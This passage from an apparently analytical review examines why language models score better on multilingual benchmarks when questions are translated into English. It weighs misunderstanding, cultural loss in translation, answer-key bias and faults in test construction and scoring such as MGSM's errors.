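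| Model | Wrong answers judged to be misunderstandings | Share of wrong answers (%) | Share of all 1,250 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 358 of 433 | 83 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 of 346 | 84 | 23.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92 of 157 | 59 | 7.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 59 of 142 | 42 | 4.7 |

This strongly supports the view for the Qwen models. For gpt-oss-120b, misunderstandings are a minority of the errors and affect under 5 per cent of all questions. The judge saw only the final responses, which often leave out uncertainty that appears in the reasoning trace. In one Swahili problem, a family adopts 7 kittens, one of its cats has three times that many, and the other has 12. The trace from gpt-oss-20b showed uncertainty about several phrases, then tripled 12 instead of 7. The final response gave 55 kittens instead of 40 and didn't mention the uncertainty.

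### Translating only when it helps

Kang and colleagues used their detector for selective translation. The model first attempts the question, and if the detector flags a misunderstanding, the model tries again with GPT-4.1's translation inserted in its trace. Qwen3-4B's average on the easy PolyMath problems rose from 81.1 to 88.0 per cent with only 19.3 per cent of questions translated. Translating every question gave 89.4 per cent. The detector triggered translation for 86.4 per cent of the Swahili questions and 3.7 per cent of the German ones. On the MMLU-ProX questions, the method recovered a smaller share of the possible gain, raising the average from 72.7 to 74.3 per cent, compared with 76.5 per cent for full translation.

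The detector did nearly as well with only the first 2,048 tokens of the trace, and selective translation still reached 87.6 per cent. This fits the idea that the trouble starts at the beginning, but the opening of a trace also shows which language the question is in, and for Swahili the language alone is nearly enough to decide whether to translate.

In *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, Kang and Kim used a method they call LUAR to train the model to decide for itself when to translate. For each training question, they sampled four answers without a translation and four with the English reference version. They labelled translation useful if it led to at least two more correct answers out of four. They first trained the model on successful examples of both kinds, so that it learned to call a translator in the middle of its reasoning. Then they used reinforcement learning,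 in which the model tries many answers and becomes more likely to produce those with higher rewards. Wrong answers earned nothing, while a correct answer earned 1 point without the translator, 1.1 if the model called it when translation was useful, and 0.9 if it called it unnecessarily.

The training questions were in Arabic, Thai and Swahili. On three levels of PolyMath and on MMLU-ProX, LUAR raised Qwen3-4B's average from 44.93 to 54.39 per cent while translating 20.3 per cent of the questions. Translating every question, without training, reached 55.39 per cent. Reinforcement learning for correct answers alone, with no translator, reached 45.97 per cent.

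Some of LUAR's gain does not come from translation. Kang and Kim limited responses to 12,288 tokens, while the earlier study had allowed 32,768. Qwen3-4B's English score on the hard PolyMath problems was 53.9 per cent in the earlier study and 23.2 in theirs, probably because many attempts reached the token limit. LUAR raised that English score to 30.9 without calling the translator, and it shortened the model's average output from 9,251 tokens to 6,623. Because of the shorter output, LUAR also cost 7 per cent less to run than the original model, even with the translator's fees. At equal length it would have cost 21 per cent more.

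The easy problems give a cleaner comparison, since the English score stayed at 95.7. LUAR raised the average from 64.4 to 82.9 per cent, and almost all of the gain came from Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. Yoruba and Zulu were not in the training data, so the model had learned something more general than to translate Swahili. However, GPT-4.1 had also produced the Yoruba and Zulu versions of these problems, so when the model called GPT-4.1, it was translating its own translations back into English. The MMLU-ProX versions were translated by another model and reviewed by humans, and GPT-4.1's translations still raised the untrained model's score from 42.3 to 64.3 per cent in Yoruba and from 41.0 to 68.4 in Zulu.

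Kang and Kim tested whether LUAR responds to individual questions or just to languages. They compared questions that the original model always solved directly with questions that it solved only when given a translation. In Yoruba, LUAR called the translator for 61.3 per cent of the questions that needed translation and 22.8 per cent of those that didn't, which suggests that it does distinguish between questions. But it called the translator for only 2 of the 26 Telugu questions that needed translation, and for none of the 25 in Thai and Bengali. It seems to have learned to do without translation in those languages, and its Telugu score on the easy problems stayed at 68 per cent, when full translation would have raised it to 82.

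### What the language of the reasoning adds

The models in the experiments above reasoned mostly in English, so the results can't show how much accuracy they would lose by reasoning in the language of the question. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* made that comparison with six open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers controlled the language of the reasoning trace with instructions and a translated opening phrase, and tested the models on school maths problems (MGSM) and 198 expert-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). The advantage of reasoning in English was larger for lower-resource languages, and much larger on the science questions than on the maths problems.

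English reasoning also produced what the researchers call "Lost in Translation" errors, in which the English trace omits or mistranslates something in the question. GPT-4o-mini checked the wrong answers of QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, for these errors. On MGSM, it found them in 77 per cent of the wrong answers in low-resource languages and 30 per cent in high-resource ones. On GPQA the gap was narrower, at 44 and 33 per cent. These figures broadly agree with the misunderstanding view, though GPT-4o-mini matched human annotators on only 77 per cent of a sample of 150.

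The paper's further claim, that reasoning in the original language would have avoided these errors, has less support, because the judge was told to assess only the English trace. In the paper's example, a Hindi problem, Mike exchanges letters with three pen pals. Reasoning in English, the model wrote that he sends two letters a week, which the researchers read as two in total, and it answered 2 hours instead of 3. Reasoning in Hindi, it assumed two letters to each pen pal and got the right answer. But the Hindi word for "each" stands next to "week", so the sentence can be read either way, and the Hindi version was a machine translation. The model may have just guessed correctly what a badly worded question meant.

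Other work suggests that the answer depends on how long the reasoning is. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) found that for long reasoning, the language a model reasons in affects the gap more than the language of the question does. With shorter reasoning, comprehension matters more. On MMLU-ProX, reasoning in Chinese or French even beat reasoning in English for models with 32 billion parameters. This is consistent with the results of Kang and colleagues, whose models reasoned in English and so had already avoided most of the difficulty of long reasoning in another language.

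Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, separated the two effects by training. For each of five languages, they trained two models from the base version of Qwen3-8B, each on about 10 billion tokens. Both models were trained on questions and answers in that language, but one learned to reason in it and the other in English. They also gave the first model the English versions of the test questions while it still reasoned in its own language. The table shows how much each change added to the first model's average score over five tests of maths, science, general knowledge and code.

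| Language | Question in English, reasoning unchanged | Reasoning in English, question unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.31 | 1.91 |
| German | 1.35 | 3.08 |
| French | 1.42 | 2.68 |
| Chinese | 3.74 | 3.09 |
| Swahili | 5.45 | 3.54 |

The language of the question matters more in Swahili and Chinese, as Kang and colleagues would expect, while the language of the reasoning matters more in the European languages. The second column compares two separately trained models, so small differences there could come from the training. The effect of the reasoning language also varies with the difficulty of the problems. The model that reasoned in Swahili scored 3.5 points higher than its English-reasoning counterpart on school maths, but 12 points lower on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

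The models' weights also suggest a division between language and reasoning. Training in different languages changed the middle layers similarly but the first and last layers differently. When Lasbordes and colleagues replaced the Swahili model's middle layers with those of the English-trained model, its average score rose from 67.0 to 69.1 per cent, and it still reasoned in Swahili. The English model's middle layers were evidently better at reasoning, so reading the question was not the Swahili model's only weakness.

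Both effects are small next to the 58.7 points that Qwen3-4B gained in Swahili from English text. Training in the language seems to have removed most of the problem. On a corrected version of MGSM, the model trained only in English solved 35.9 per cent of the Swahili problems, while the one trained to reason in Swahili solved 93.2 per cent. TAPO helped Qwen3-4B's Swahili far less, but Kang and Kim used only about 20,000 problems across three languages, whereas Lasbordes and colleagues used roughly half a million examples for each language.

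## The view that translation removes what the question was testing

Kang and colleagues counted a model's error on a Swahili maths problem as a failure to understand the question if the model solved the English version. This inference holds only if the two versions are the same question. Some researchers doubt that they are when the question depends on how people in a particular place speak or live. On their view, the English score measures how well the model answers a different question, which may be easier or harder than the original.

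Liu and colleagues hold a version of this view, even though their models had the best average on six benchmarks when Google translated the questions. They argue that translation helps when a question means the same in every language, but can do harm when the answer requires deep cultural knowledge. Psychologists make a similar point about tests for people. In *Translating Tests*, Van de Vijver and Hambleton write that adapting a psychological test for another cultural group almost always takes more than a literal translation.

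A question that has lost information should usually be harder, so the most natural prediction from this view is that translation will lower scores. To explain a gain, people who hold the view have to show that the English version adds a clue, removes a difficulty or fits the answer key better.

### What changes in translation

Translation often turns several words in the original into one. *mCSQA* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024) gives the example of a Japanese question about which word for "me" suits an elderly person. The choices are わし (washi), わたし (watashi), ぼく (boku), おれ (ore) and うち (uchi). Japanese speakers associate washi with old men, but the translation system DeepL turns all five choices into "me", so the English question has no answer. In the other direction, the choices "roast", "broil", "grill", "toast" and "bake" in an English question about making a cake all become the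 Japanese verb 焼く (yaku).

Kinship terms lose distinctions in the same way. The Chinese word *niangjia* means a married woman's own family, as opposed to her husband's. In an example from *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026), the English has only "her family", which could mean either. *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026), a benchmark on kinship terms, cites earlier findings that English-centred language resources merge relatives whom other languages separate by gender, age or line of descent.

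Translation into English can remove markers of politeness altogether. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of Japanese–English translation, notes that Japanese verbs have honorific forms that mark respect and social distance, and that English has no equivalent. A question about which of two speakers is senior could be easy in Japanese but become unanswerable once the dialogue is translated into plain English.

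Translating local institutions and measures causes problems even when an English word exists. "Guardian Council" is an accurate name for the body that vets Iran's laws and election candidates, but a model given the English name may not retrieve what it learned about the body from Persian text. In another example from *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, the Chinese unit *li*, about half a kilometre, becomes "miles", which makes the distance more than three times as long.

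Proverbs and wordplay depend on the exact words. Liu and colleagues use an exam question about a Swahili proverb to illustrate the harm translation can do. In a well-known Japanese children's riddle, the question is which *pan* (bread) nobody can eat, and the answer is *furaipan*, a frying pan. That answer no longer works when the question about bread is translated into English. MultiNRC includes wordplay among its native questions for this reason.

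Translation can also add information. Japanese speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, but English normally needs one, so the translator has to supply it. Translation systems often guess wrongly, giving a character the wrong gender or swapping who did what to whom. *BHASA* (Leong, Susanto and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, tests whether models can work out who did what in sentences with dropped pronouns. Translating those sentences into English first would answer part of the question, rightly or wrongly, before the model saw it.

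Some additions do not come from the original text. GPT-4's translation of a Tamil sentence about a British ship used the word "cruiser" and matched the English reference version exactly. Leong and colleagues treat this as a sign that GPT-4 had seen the English version in training.

They also use translation as a test of understanding. Linguists who natively speak Indonesian or Tamil score a model's English translations from 0 to 2 on how well they keep the meaning of idioms and repeated words. A low score means the model missed a nuance or failed to express it in English. So in self-translation, it can be hard to tell whether the model lost content while translating or didn't understand it in the first place.

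### Persian stories that became harder

The most detailed evidence is about Persian. For *PERCUL*, Moosavi Monazzah, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2025) started with 709 topics that native speakers proposed in areas such as food, dress, architecture and rituals. They kept the 556 on which a second group fully agreed and added 36 social norms from an existing dataset. For each topic, annotators wrote down facts that would help a Persian reader recognise it, relying mainly on their own knowledge.

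GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned these facts into short Persian stories that hint at the topic without naming it. Two annotators then corrected or rewrote the stories without knowing which model had produced them. The models also proposed wrong answers, and annotators chose three for each story. This gave 592 multiple-choice questions.

In one story, Maryam comes home and says she is top of her class. Her mother fetches a small container, fragrant smoke fills the room, and she circles her daughter while silently reciting a prayer. The right answer is that the mother burned espand, the seeds of wild rue, which Iranians burn to ward off the evil eye. One of the wrong answers is that she lit an incense stick.

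The models had learned mostly from English, so translation might have been expected to help. The researchers translated the questions with GPT-4o, whose translations they had found better than Google's, and tested the best model from each of five families. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The overall scores weight the 11 categories equally.

| Model | All categories, Persian | All categories, English | Architecture, Persian | Architecture, English |
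|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.7 | 67.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 69.1 | 81.4 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.9 | 65.4 | 86.0 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71.7 | 65.1 | 79.1 | 58.1 |
| Command R+ | 71.0 | 58.0 | 79.1 | 58.1 |

All five models, which date from 2024, scored 6.6 to 14.5 points lower in English than in Persian. The difference depended on the topic. Claude lost 28.5 points on everyday objects and nothing on dress, while Llama got four more of the 29 questions on rituals right in English.

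In Persian, the models answered between 34 and 40 of the 43 architecture questions correctly. In English, four models got 25 right and the fifth got 24. If they got largely the same questions right in English, which the scores alone can't show, translation had made the other questions practically unanswerable for any model.

To find the reasons for the losses, the researchers examined the questions that Claude had answered correctly in Persian but wrongly in English. Its scores by category imply at least 84 of these. In about 19 per cent, the translation was correct but lost a cultural nuance, such as the meaning that respect for bread has in Persian culture but not in the West. In about 27 per cent, the translation was wrong because English had no equivalent. For example, Persian has different names for the bowls that hold powdered sugar, sugar cubes and nabat (crystallised sugar), but all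 of them were translated as "sugar bowl". In the remaining 54 per cent, the translation was accurate and Claude still chose the wrong answer.

The researchers attributed fewer than half of these errors to lost content and did not explain the rest. Claude may have learned about these customs mainly from Persian text and found it harder to recall them in English. It would then have an ability in Persian that it fails to use in English, the reverse of what Etxaniz and colleagues described. The researchers may also have missed some nuances that were lost in translation. Some errors would probably have appeared after any rewording, because the sample contained only questions that Claude had got right the first time. Testing Claude on Persian paraphrases of the same stories would show how many.

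Fewer questions went from wrong to right in English than from right to wrong. Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues attribute the gains to explanations that GPT-4o added, such as "a type of Persian drum" after *tombak* and "Persian lamb stew" after *abgoosht*. In a test of whether a model knows Persian culture, these additions give away part of the answer. Explicitation can therefore raise scores without improving understanding.

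Claude and GPT-4o had drafted the stories, which might have given them an advantage in Persian. This can't be the main reason for the drop, because Gemini and Command R+ had not written any of them and lost about as much. Translation quality is harder to rule out. On *MultiLoKo* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge in 31 languages, machine translation led to lower scores than human translation. A skilled human translator might have distinguished the three sugar bowls by describing what each one holds, but the description would have been a clue.

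### Users' requests and school examinations

Liu and colleagues suspected that benchmarks translated from English contained too little local culture to show this kind of harm, so they took real requests in ten languages from ShareGPT, a website for sharing conversations with ChatGPT. Most languages had 100 requests, but there were only 53 in Romanian and Norwegian. The models answered each request as written and again after Google translated it into English. Google then translated the English response back into the user's language, and GPT-4o rated both responses from 1 to 10.

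A November 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) did better with the original requests than with the translations in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish. In lower-resource languages, it sometimes did better with the originals and sometimes with the translations. Llama-2-70B, from July 2023, did better with the translations in all ten languages.

GPT-4o also judged that between 30 per cent (Ukrainian) and 74 per cent (Romanian) of requests required local cultural knowledge. On these requests alone, ChatGPT still did better with the originals in the same three languages, and Llama still did better with translations in every language. For Llama, the benefit of reading English outweighed the loss of any cultural content in translation.

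GPT-4o seems to have applied a loose standard. In the paper's example, a user wants a few lines of Chinese dialogue turned into a livelier script. One character has asked another for help moving some things and complains that the other is busy with email. GPT-4o labeled the request as needing cultural knowledge, although the scene could take place almost anywhere.

Translating the responses is a bigger problem. A response translated by Google may read less naturally, and GPT-4o could have marked it down for that. ChatGPT's better results with the original requests may therefore reflect the wording of its answers more than its understanding of the questions. The same problem affects XL-Sum, a collection of news articles that Liu and colleagues used to test summarization. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat's score in Chinese fell from 41.3 to 31.3 with Google's translations. But the score counts words shared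 with a reference summary, and the model's summary had to be translated back into Chinese before it was scored.

Multiple-choice examinations avoid this difficulty because the answer is only a letter or number. Liu and colleagues used the language and social science questions in M3Exam, up to 500 per language in each subject. They added Yi-34B-Chat (November 2023) and Qwen1.5-72B-Chat (February 2024), both strong in Chinese and English. Translation lowered both models' scores on the Chinese questions. It raised Llama's scores in every language and had mixed effects on ChatGPT's.

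All the models received the same Google translations of the questions, so the different results in Chinese must depend on the models. Llama performed poorly enough in Chinese that switching to English helped despite any loss of content. Qwen and Yi had less to gain from English, so the harm from translation showed in their scores. Liu and colleagues attribute that harm to translationese, but a loss of cultural information in translation could produce the same scores. In other languages, translation could still help these two models, especially Yi.

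If this explanation is right, translation should hurt performance on cultural questions more as models get better at reading the original. The models in these experiments are now several generations old. Newer sets of culturally specific questions, including MultiNRC, CulturALL and CARE, make it possible to test this prediction on recent models.

### Common sense that belongs to one language

Japanese pronouns show that some questions depend on a particular language, but not how common such questions are. Sakai and colleagues tried to measure this with a test they built separately in eight languages instead of translating. They started from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and had GPT-3.5 write questions and then try to answer them. The questions it answered correctly formed the easy set. Two crowd workers checked the questions it got wrong, and those that both accepted formed the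 hard set.

The researchers then trained XLM-R, an older multilingual model, on the questions in one language and tested it in the others. For most pairs of languages, its accuracy on the easy questions was no more than 10 per cent lower than when it was trained in the test language. On the hard questions, the loss was more than 20 per cent. Sakai and colleagues conclude that questions requiring deeper common sense also require training in the language itself.

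However, the hard questions are just those that GPT-3.5 got wrong. One of them asks, in English, which aquatic animals are common in the open sea, and the right answer is "oceanic fish" rather than "marine life". Answering it requires careful reading but no knowledge of English-speaking culture. People also did worse on the hard questions, and Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that some may be faulty.

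Another of their experiments suggests that the language-specific part is fairly small. They trained XLM-R on all eight languages together, then on all but the test language. Without Chinese training questions, its accuracy on the hard Chinese set fell from 53.7 to 48.7 per cent. In French it fell only from 38.8 to 38.6. If most of the hard questions required knowledge found in only one language, these losses should have been much larger.

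### Whose answers the key contains

When researchers translate a test and keep its English answer key, they assume that the right answer for English speakers is right for everyone.

Suppose a test asks which day the working week begins, and the answer key says Monday. A model that reads the question in Arabic might answer Sunday, which is correct in Egypt and Saudi Arabia, and be marked wrong. Once the question is translated into English, nothing in it points to an Arabic-speaking country, so the model answers Monday and its score rises, although it understood the question both times. This version of the argument predicts a gain from translation, whereas the version based on lost content does not. If Arabic speakers had written the key, the same translation would have lowered the score.

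It is unclear how many test questions have this problem. GlobalMMLU is a multilingual version of MMLU, an English test of academic and professional knowledge, with labels for cultural content. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27.8 per cent of GlobalMMLU questions are culturally sensitive. The answers may be wrong for other readers in fewer cases, because a question that names an American law has the same answer in any language, even if few people outside the United States would know it.

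Translation is more likely to change judgements about offensive language. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compares accuracy across languages on 19 groups of tasks. On a human-translated toxicity test, accuracy fell by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai, while accuracy at identifying a text's topic stayed about the same. The models may have failed to recognise Swahili insults, or the original labels may no longer have fitted the translated sentences. Accuracy across all safety tasks fell by 15 points in Swahili but only 5 in Tamil. A language model had translated the toxic texts into Tamil, perhaps making them milder or more English-sounding.

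Models' wrong answers could help show whether the English answer key is wrong for the translated question or the models misread the question. If the key is at fault, models should tend to choose the answer that local speakers would give, whereas misreading should produce more scattered errors. Researchers can also have native speakers answer the translated questions before accepting the English key. The XCOPA translators did something close to this when they chose the right answers before translating.

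### Agreement with users' preferences

If translated tests miss what matters to speakers of a language, their results should agree less well with those speakers' opinions of the models. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, a survey of 2,024 studies. They ranked 30 models by benchmark score and compared the rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' responses. In Chinese, the correlation was 0.68 for CMMLU, a test drawn from Chinese examinations. For MMLU translated into Chinese, it was 0.47 with Google's translation and 0.49 with the human translation in GlobalMMLU.

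These figures are often relevant to arguments for native tests, but they cover only one language and one native exam. They are also imprecise, since they are based on 30 models. By a standard approximation, the 95 per cent interval around 0.49 runs from about 0.15 to 0.72.

Some translated tests had higher correlations than the native one. In Chinese, the correlation was 0.86 for MGSM and 0.82 for ARC, a set of science questions that Google had translated. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends less on language and suffers less from poor translation. The subject of a test therefore seems to matter at least as much as where its questions came from.

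Thellmann and colleagues raise a further objection, which is that strong models do well on almost any test, so two rankings can agree without measuring the same thing. They gave 29 models MMLU questions that DeepL had translated into five Nordic and Baltic languages, along with native tests in those languages. The rankings agreed closely for Skolprov, which consists of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing questions, with a correlation of 0.89. For SwedishFacts, about Swedish people and events, it was 0.51. (These are Kendall correlations, which are not directly comparable with the Spearman correlations that Wu and colleagues used.)

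The researchers then checked whether the translated scores helped predict the native ones after accounting for each model's size and reading ability in the language. They did for Skolprov and for a Norwegian quiz with a good deal of local content, but not clearly for SwedishFacts. The Norwegian result suggests that cultural content alone doesn't make a translated test useless. SwedishFacts was the only test without multiple-choice answers, which may explain some of the difference.

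Both studies compare rankings of models, which can stay the same even if translation lowers every score. They support using native tests for local knowledge, but they don't measure how well models answer native questions translated into English.

### The problem of arithmetic

School arithmetic has little cultural content for translation to remove, yet some of the largest gains from translation are in arithmetic. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT's gain on MGSM was largest in Telugu, where Google's translations raised its score from 10.0 to 67.2 per cent.

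Lost content can't explain these gains. In the robe problem, Google's translation changed "bolts" to "pieces", but the answer was still 3. A more serious change of unit, such as replacing *li* with miles, would be more likely to cause an error than to prevent one. The answer key can't explain the gains either, because the correct total is the same for Telugu and English speakers.

Explicitation could help with an occasional unclear phrase, but to explain the gain it would have to make more than half of the Telugu problems solvable. ChatGPT also reached 42.8 per cent in Telugu with its own translations, so much of the gain did not depend on anything Google had added.

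Arithmetic may be a smaller part of the problem in newer models. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, scores on reasoning tasks fell by an average of 4 points in both Swahili and Tamil, while scores on knowledge tasks fell by 13 points in Swahili and 20 in Tamil. Cultural content and the choice of answer key are more likely to matter for knowledge tasks than for reasoning tasks. Supporters of this view can therefore argue that a gain on MGSM is a poor predictor of how translation will affect a question about a proverb or a custom. But this view doesn't explain why ChatGPT failed nine out of ten arithmetic problems in Telugu.

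## The view that the gain comes from how the tests were made

The Telugu arithmetic problems that ChatGPT failed were originally written in English. Translators put them into Telugu for MGSM, and Google Translate then put them back into English. According to the third reading, the gain arises because translating the problems into Telugu made them harder, and translating them back undid some of the damage by roughly restoring the original English.

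The first translation could damage a question by introducing an outright error or a surface pattern, such as unnatural phrasing, that confuses a model even though the meaning is right. If the model saw the published English question in training, English wording could also help it recall the answer. These effects don't all raise the same scores, and translation errors explain less of the gain from translate-test than one might expect.

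### Faults that a second translation can repair

Some translation faults disappear when a question is translated back into English. In *Discovered Problems in PolyMath Dataset*, dardem, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists faults found during work on an extension of PolyMath. One German problem has "3 Paar Shorts", a literal copy of "3 pairs of shorts", where Germans would normally write "3 Shorts". The Spanish problems call a convex hull a *casco convexo*, using the word for a ship's hull, instead of an *envoltura convexa*. A literal translation into English would probably restore the original phrase in both cases. A model that didn't recognise *casco convexo* could then solve the problem, and the gain would look like evidence that the model's Spanish is poor.

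Errors of meaning in a translated question usually remain when it is translated back into English. In one problem, an employee earns $600 a month and gets a yearly raise of 10 per cent of her initial salary. The English question asks for her annual salary after three more years, but the Russian leaves out "annual". A careful reader of the Russian might answer $780, the monthly figure, and be marked wrong, because the answer key has $9,360. A faithful English translation of the Russian also leaves out the word, which appears only in the English reference version.

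Such errors therefore explain little of the gain from translate-test, unless the translator fixes them by guessing the original wording. Another German problem, for example, has someone working "35 Wochen pro Woche" (35 weeks per week), which a translator might well correct to "35 hours".

### Lost word overlap in XNLI

The first detailed evidence on surface patterns comes from models that are now only of historical interest. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) studied XNLI, whose translators had worked on the two sentences of each pair separately. In an invented example, if both English sentences contain the word "boy", one Spanish translation may use *niño* and the other *chico*, so the sentences no longer share the word.

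This matters because models of that period treated shared words as a sign that one sentence followed from the other. XLM-R, trained on English pairs, answered "follows" for 32.4 per cent of the English test pairs but only 27.0 per cent on average in the other languages. The true share was one third in every language. Adjusting the model to give each of the three answers equally often raised its average accuracy from 81.0 to 82.4 per cent without improving its grasp of the languages.

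The researchers also trained XLM-R on English pairs that they had machine-translated into Finnish and back, one sentence at a time. Its average rose from 81.0 to 83.2 per cent in direct inference and from 77.9 to 81.3 in translate-test. The training had adapted the model to translated text in any language, and it did slightly worse on the original English pairs.

Artetxe and colleagues built a similar test in Spanish to see what happens when English is not the source. They took sentences from five Spanish-language websites, and native speakers wrote a second sentence for each, making 2,490 pairs. Professional translators and a machine translation system each produced an English version. XLM-R scored 81.0 per cent on the Spanish, 77.5 on the professionals' English and 78.5 on the machine's. Translation into English lowered the score, as the third reading predicts.

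But XLM-R also lost accuracy with translate-test on XNLI, where the other languages were translated from English. On the development data (a separate set of pairs for tuning models), its average accuracy fell from 81.0 per cent in direct inference to 77.9 in translate-test, and its Spanish accuracy fell from 85.5 to 84.2. Machine translation into English lowered Spanish accuracy by 1.3 points when the Spanish came from English and by 2.5 points when it was original. The direction of translation explains at most this 1.2-point difference, and the two tests also differed in their texts and translation systems.

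A more basic problem with using these results to explain a gain is that lost overlap should make translate-test look worse. A translate-test question in XNLI has been translated twice, and Artetxe and colleagues argue that this doubles the harm. The second translation does not restore the lost overlap, because the system translates each sentence without seeing the other. Lost overlap does help explain why scores outside English looked so low.

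It is also unlikely to matter much for arithmetic, since a translator sees a whole MGSM problem at once. Artetxe and colleagues found no clear effect on direct inference in two question-answering tests whose translators could see the relevant text. Literal phrases such as *casco convexo* could still be a source of gains, but XNLI doesn't measure how common they are.

### Errors in MGSM and in its scoring

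Stronger evidence comes from MGSM itself. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, tested eleven models on it. GPT-5 scored 97.6 per cent in English and 95.2 in Swahili, but only 80.0 in French. French was also the worst language for four of the other models. A model that reads Swahili well should have no trouble with French, so they looked for faults in the test.

Part of the problem was a widely used scoring program from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. It takes the last number after the word for "answer", deletes any commas, treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. French often uses commas and full stops the other way round, so the program read "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2. With a better program, GPT-5's French score rose to 90.0 per cent on the same questions. In Bengali, Google's Gemma 3 27B often wrote its answers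 in Bengali numerals, which the program marked wrong. Converting the numerals raised its score from 45.2 to 86.4 per cent.

Scoring faults of this kind can look like a benefit of translation. A model that receives the question in English will probably write "2,000" or "2000", which the program reads correctly. Its score goes up even if it had understood the French question perfectly. English chain-of-thought could produce the same false gain by changing how the model writes its answer. Whether this inflated any of the gains reported from 2022 onwards depends on how each study extracted its answers.

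The translated questions also contained errors, although professionals did the translation. The answer to one English problem is the number of girls who are not in the scouts, but in the German version it is the number who are. In another, "every second glass costs only 60% of the price" became "each additional glass" in German, so four glasses would cost $14 instead of $16. In a third, an orange costs 5 less than a watermelon in the English version but 5 times less in the German one. Peter and colleagues corrected such errors and reworded 22 of the 250 English questions, most of them because they were ambiguous.

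With the corrected questions and the better scoring program, GPT-5 reached 98.4 per cent in French and 99.6 in English. The gap shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions. The scoring program had not lowered GPT-5's Japanese score, and the corrected questions alone raised it from 91.2 to 100 per cent.

The next table shows each of five models' average score over the ten languages other than English, and the difference between that average and the model's English score in percentage points.

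| Model | Original questions and scoring | Better scoring only | Better scoring and corrected questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9.6 | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.0 | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.6 | 9.3 | 6.8 |

On the corrected questions, the gap with English almost disappears for the two strongest models in the table. For the smaller models, between a third and two-thirds of the gap remains, mostly in a few languages. In Swahili, gpt-oss-20b scored 81.2 per cent on the corrected questions, 18.4 points below its English score. The original gap was 22.0 points, so correcting the test reduced it only slightly. Gemma 3 12B was 12.0 points behind its English score in Swahili and 11.6 behind in Bengali.

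### Whether the corrections went too far

The way Peter and colleagues found the faulty questions favours their conclusion. They picked out the translated questions that most of the strong models failed, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again and check that the new versions kept all the relevant facts. If the models still failed, the researchers repeated the process or reworded the English original. A question that was correct but hard to read would also have gone through this process and come out in wording the models could handle. Strong models' near-perfect scores on the corrected test are therefore partly a result of how it was corrected.

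The process also missed errors that didn't stop the models from answering correctly. One German problem has "Thursday" where the English has "Tuesday", which makes it unanswerable as written, but most models worked out what it meant. The researchers found that error only by reading the questions themselves. When Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the changes by type, the largest group made questions clearer or more precise, and the second largest corrected wrong values. Part of the gap may therefore have closed because the questions were worded more clearly.

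This objection applies least to the errors that Peter and colleagues print, since anyone who reads German can check them. It is also weaker for the smaller models. Their failures weren't used to choose which questions to retranslate, and gpt-oss-20b still did badly in Swahili with the new wording. A better check would be for native speakers to review all 250 questions in each language without knowing which ones the models had failed.

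Peter and colleagues did not run translate-test, so their experiment measures the gap to English, not the gain from translation. The distinction matters little in practice for GPT-5, which scores 99 per cent in direct inference and so has almost no room to improve.

### Misread questions and faulty questions

The faults in MGSM also affect the argument that reasoning models do worse outside English because they fail to understand the question. Kang and colleagues, who put English text into a model's reasoning trace, relied heavily on the 125 easiest PolyMath problems, which come from MGSM. For the harder problems, Wang and colleagues report that between 0 and 1.6 per cent of GPT-4o's draft translations into French had content errors, compared with 15 to 20 per cent of those into Swahili. They give no such figures for the easy problems in the MGSM languages, which suggests that they reused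 the old translations without checking them again.

At least some faults carried over. The "35 weeks per week" error and the Russian salary question both appear among the easy PolyMath problems, and dardem describes another easy German problem as too incoherent to solve. The list also needs some checking, because it changes the answer to a problem about pets from 348 to 195, although 60 dogs, 120 cats and 168 rabbits add up to 348.

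The two kinds of English text that Kang and colleagues inserted give a rough idea of how much these faults matter. GPT-4.1 worked from the non-English question, so it could restore content missing there only by guessing or remembering the original. The scores below are percentages for Qwen3-4B on the easy problems.

| Language | Question only | With GPT-4.1's translation | With the English reference version |
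|---|---|---|---|
| German | 88.0 | 88.3 | 89.6 |
| Japanese | 85.3 | 87.5 | 91.5 |
| Bengali | 83.2 | 90.4 | 94.4 |
| Telugu | 69.9 | 80.5 | 87.7 |
| Swahili | 29.3 | 85.3 | 88.0 |

In Japanese, the reference version added 6.2 points, and Kang and colleagues count nearly all of that gain as a failure to understand. GPT-4.1's translation added only 2.2. The other 4.0 points could come from mistakes by GPT-4.1, but faults in the Japanese questions seem more likely, since GPT-4.1 is a strong model working from a high-resource language. Once the answers were scored properly, corrected questions also helped GPT-5 most in Japanese. If so, about two-thirds of the apparent misunderstanding in Japanese comes from faults in the test. But the 4.0 points represent only five questions, and no one has rerun the experiment on the corrected versions.

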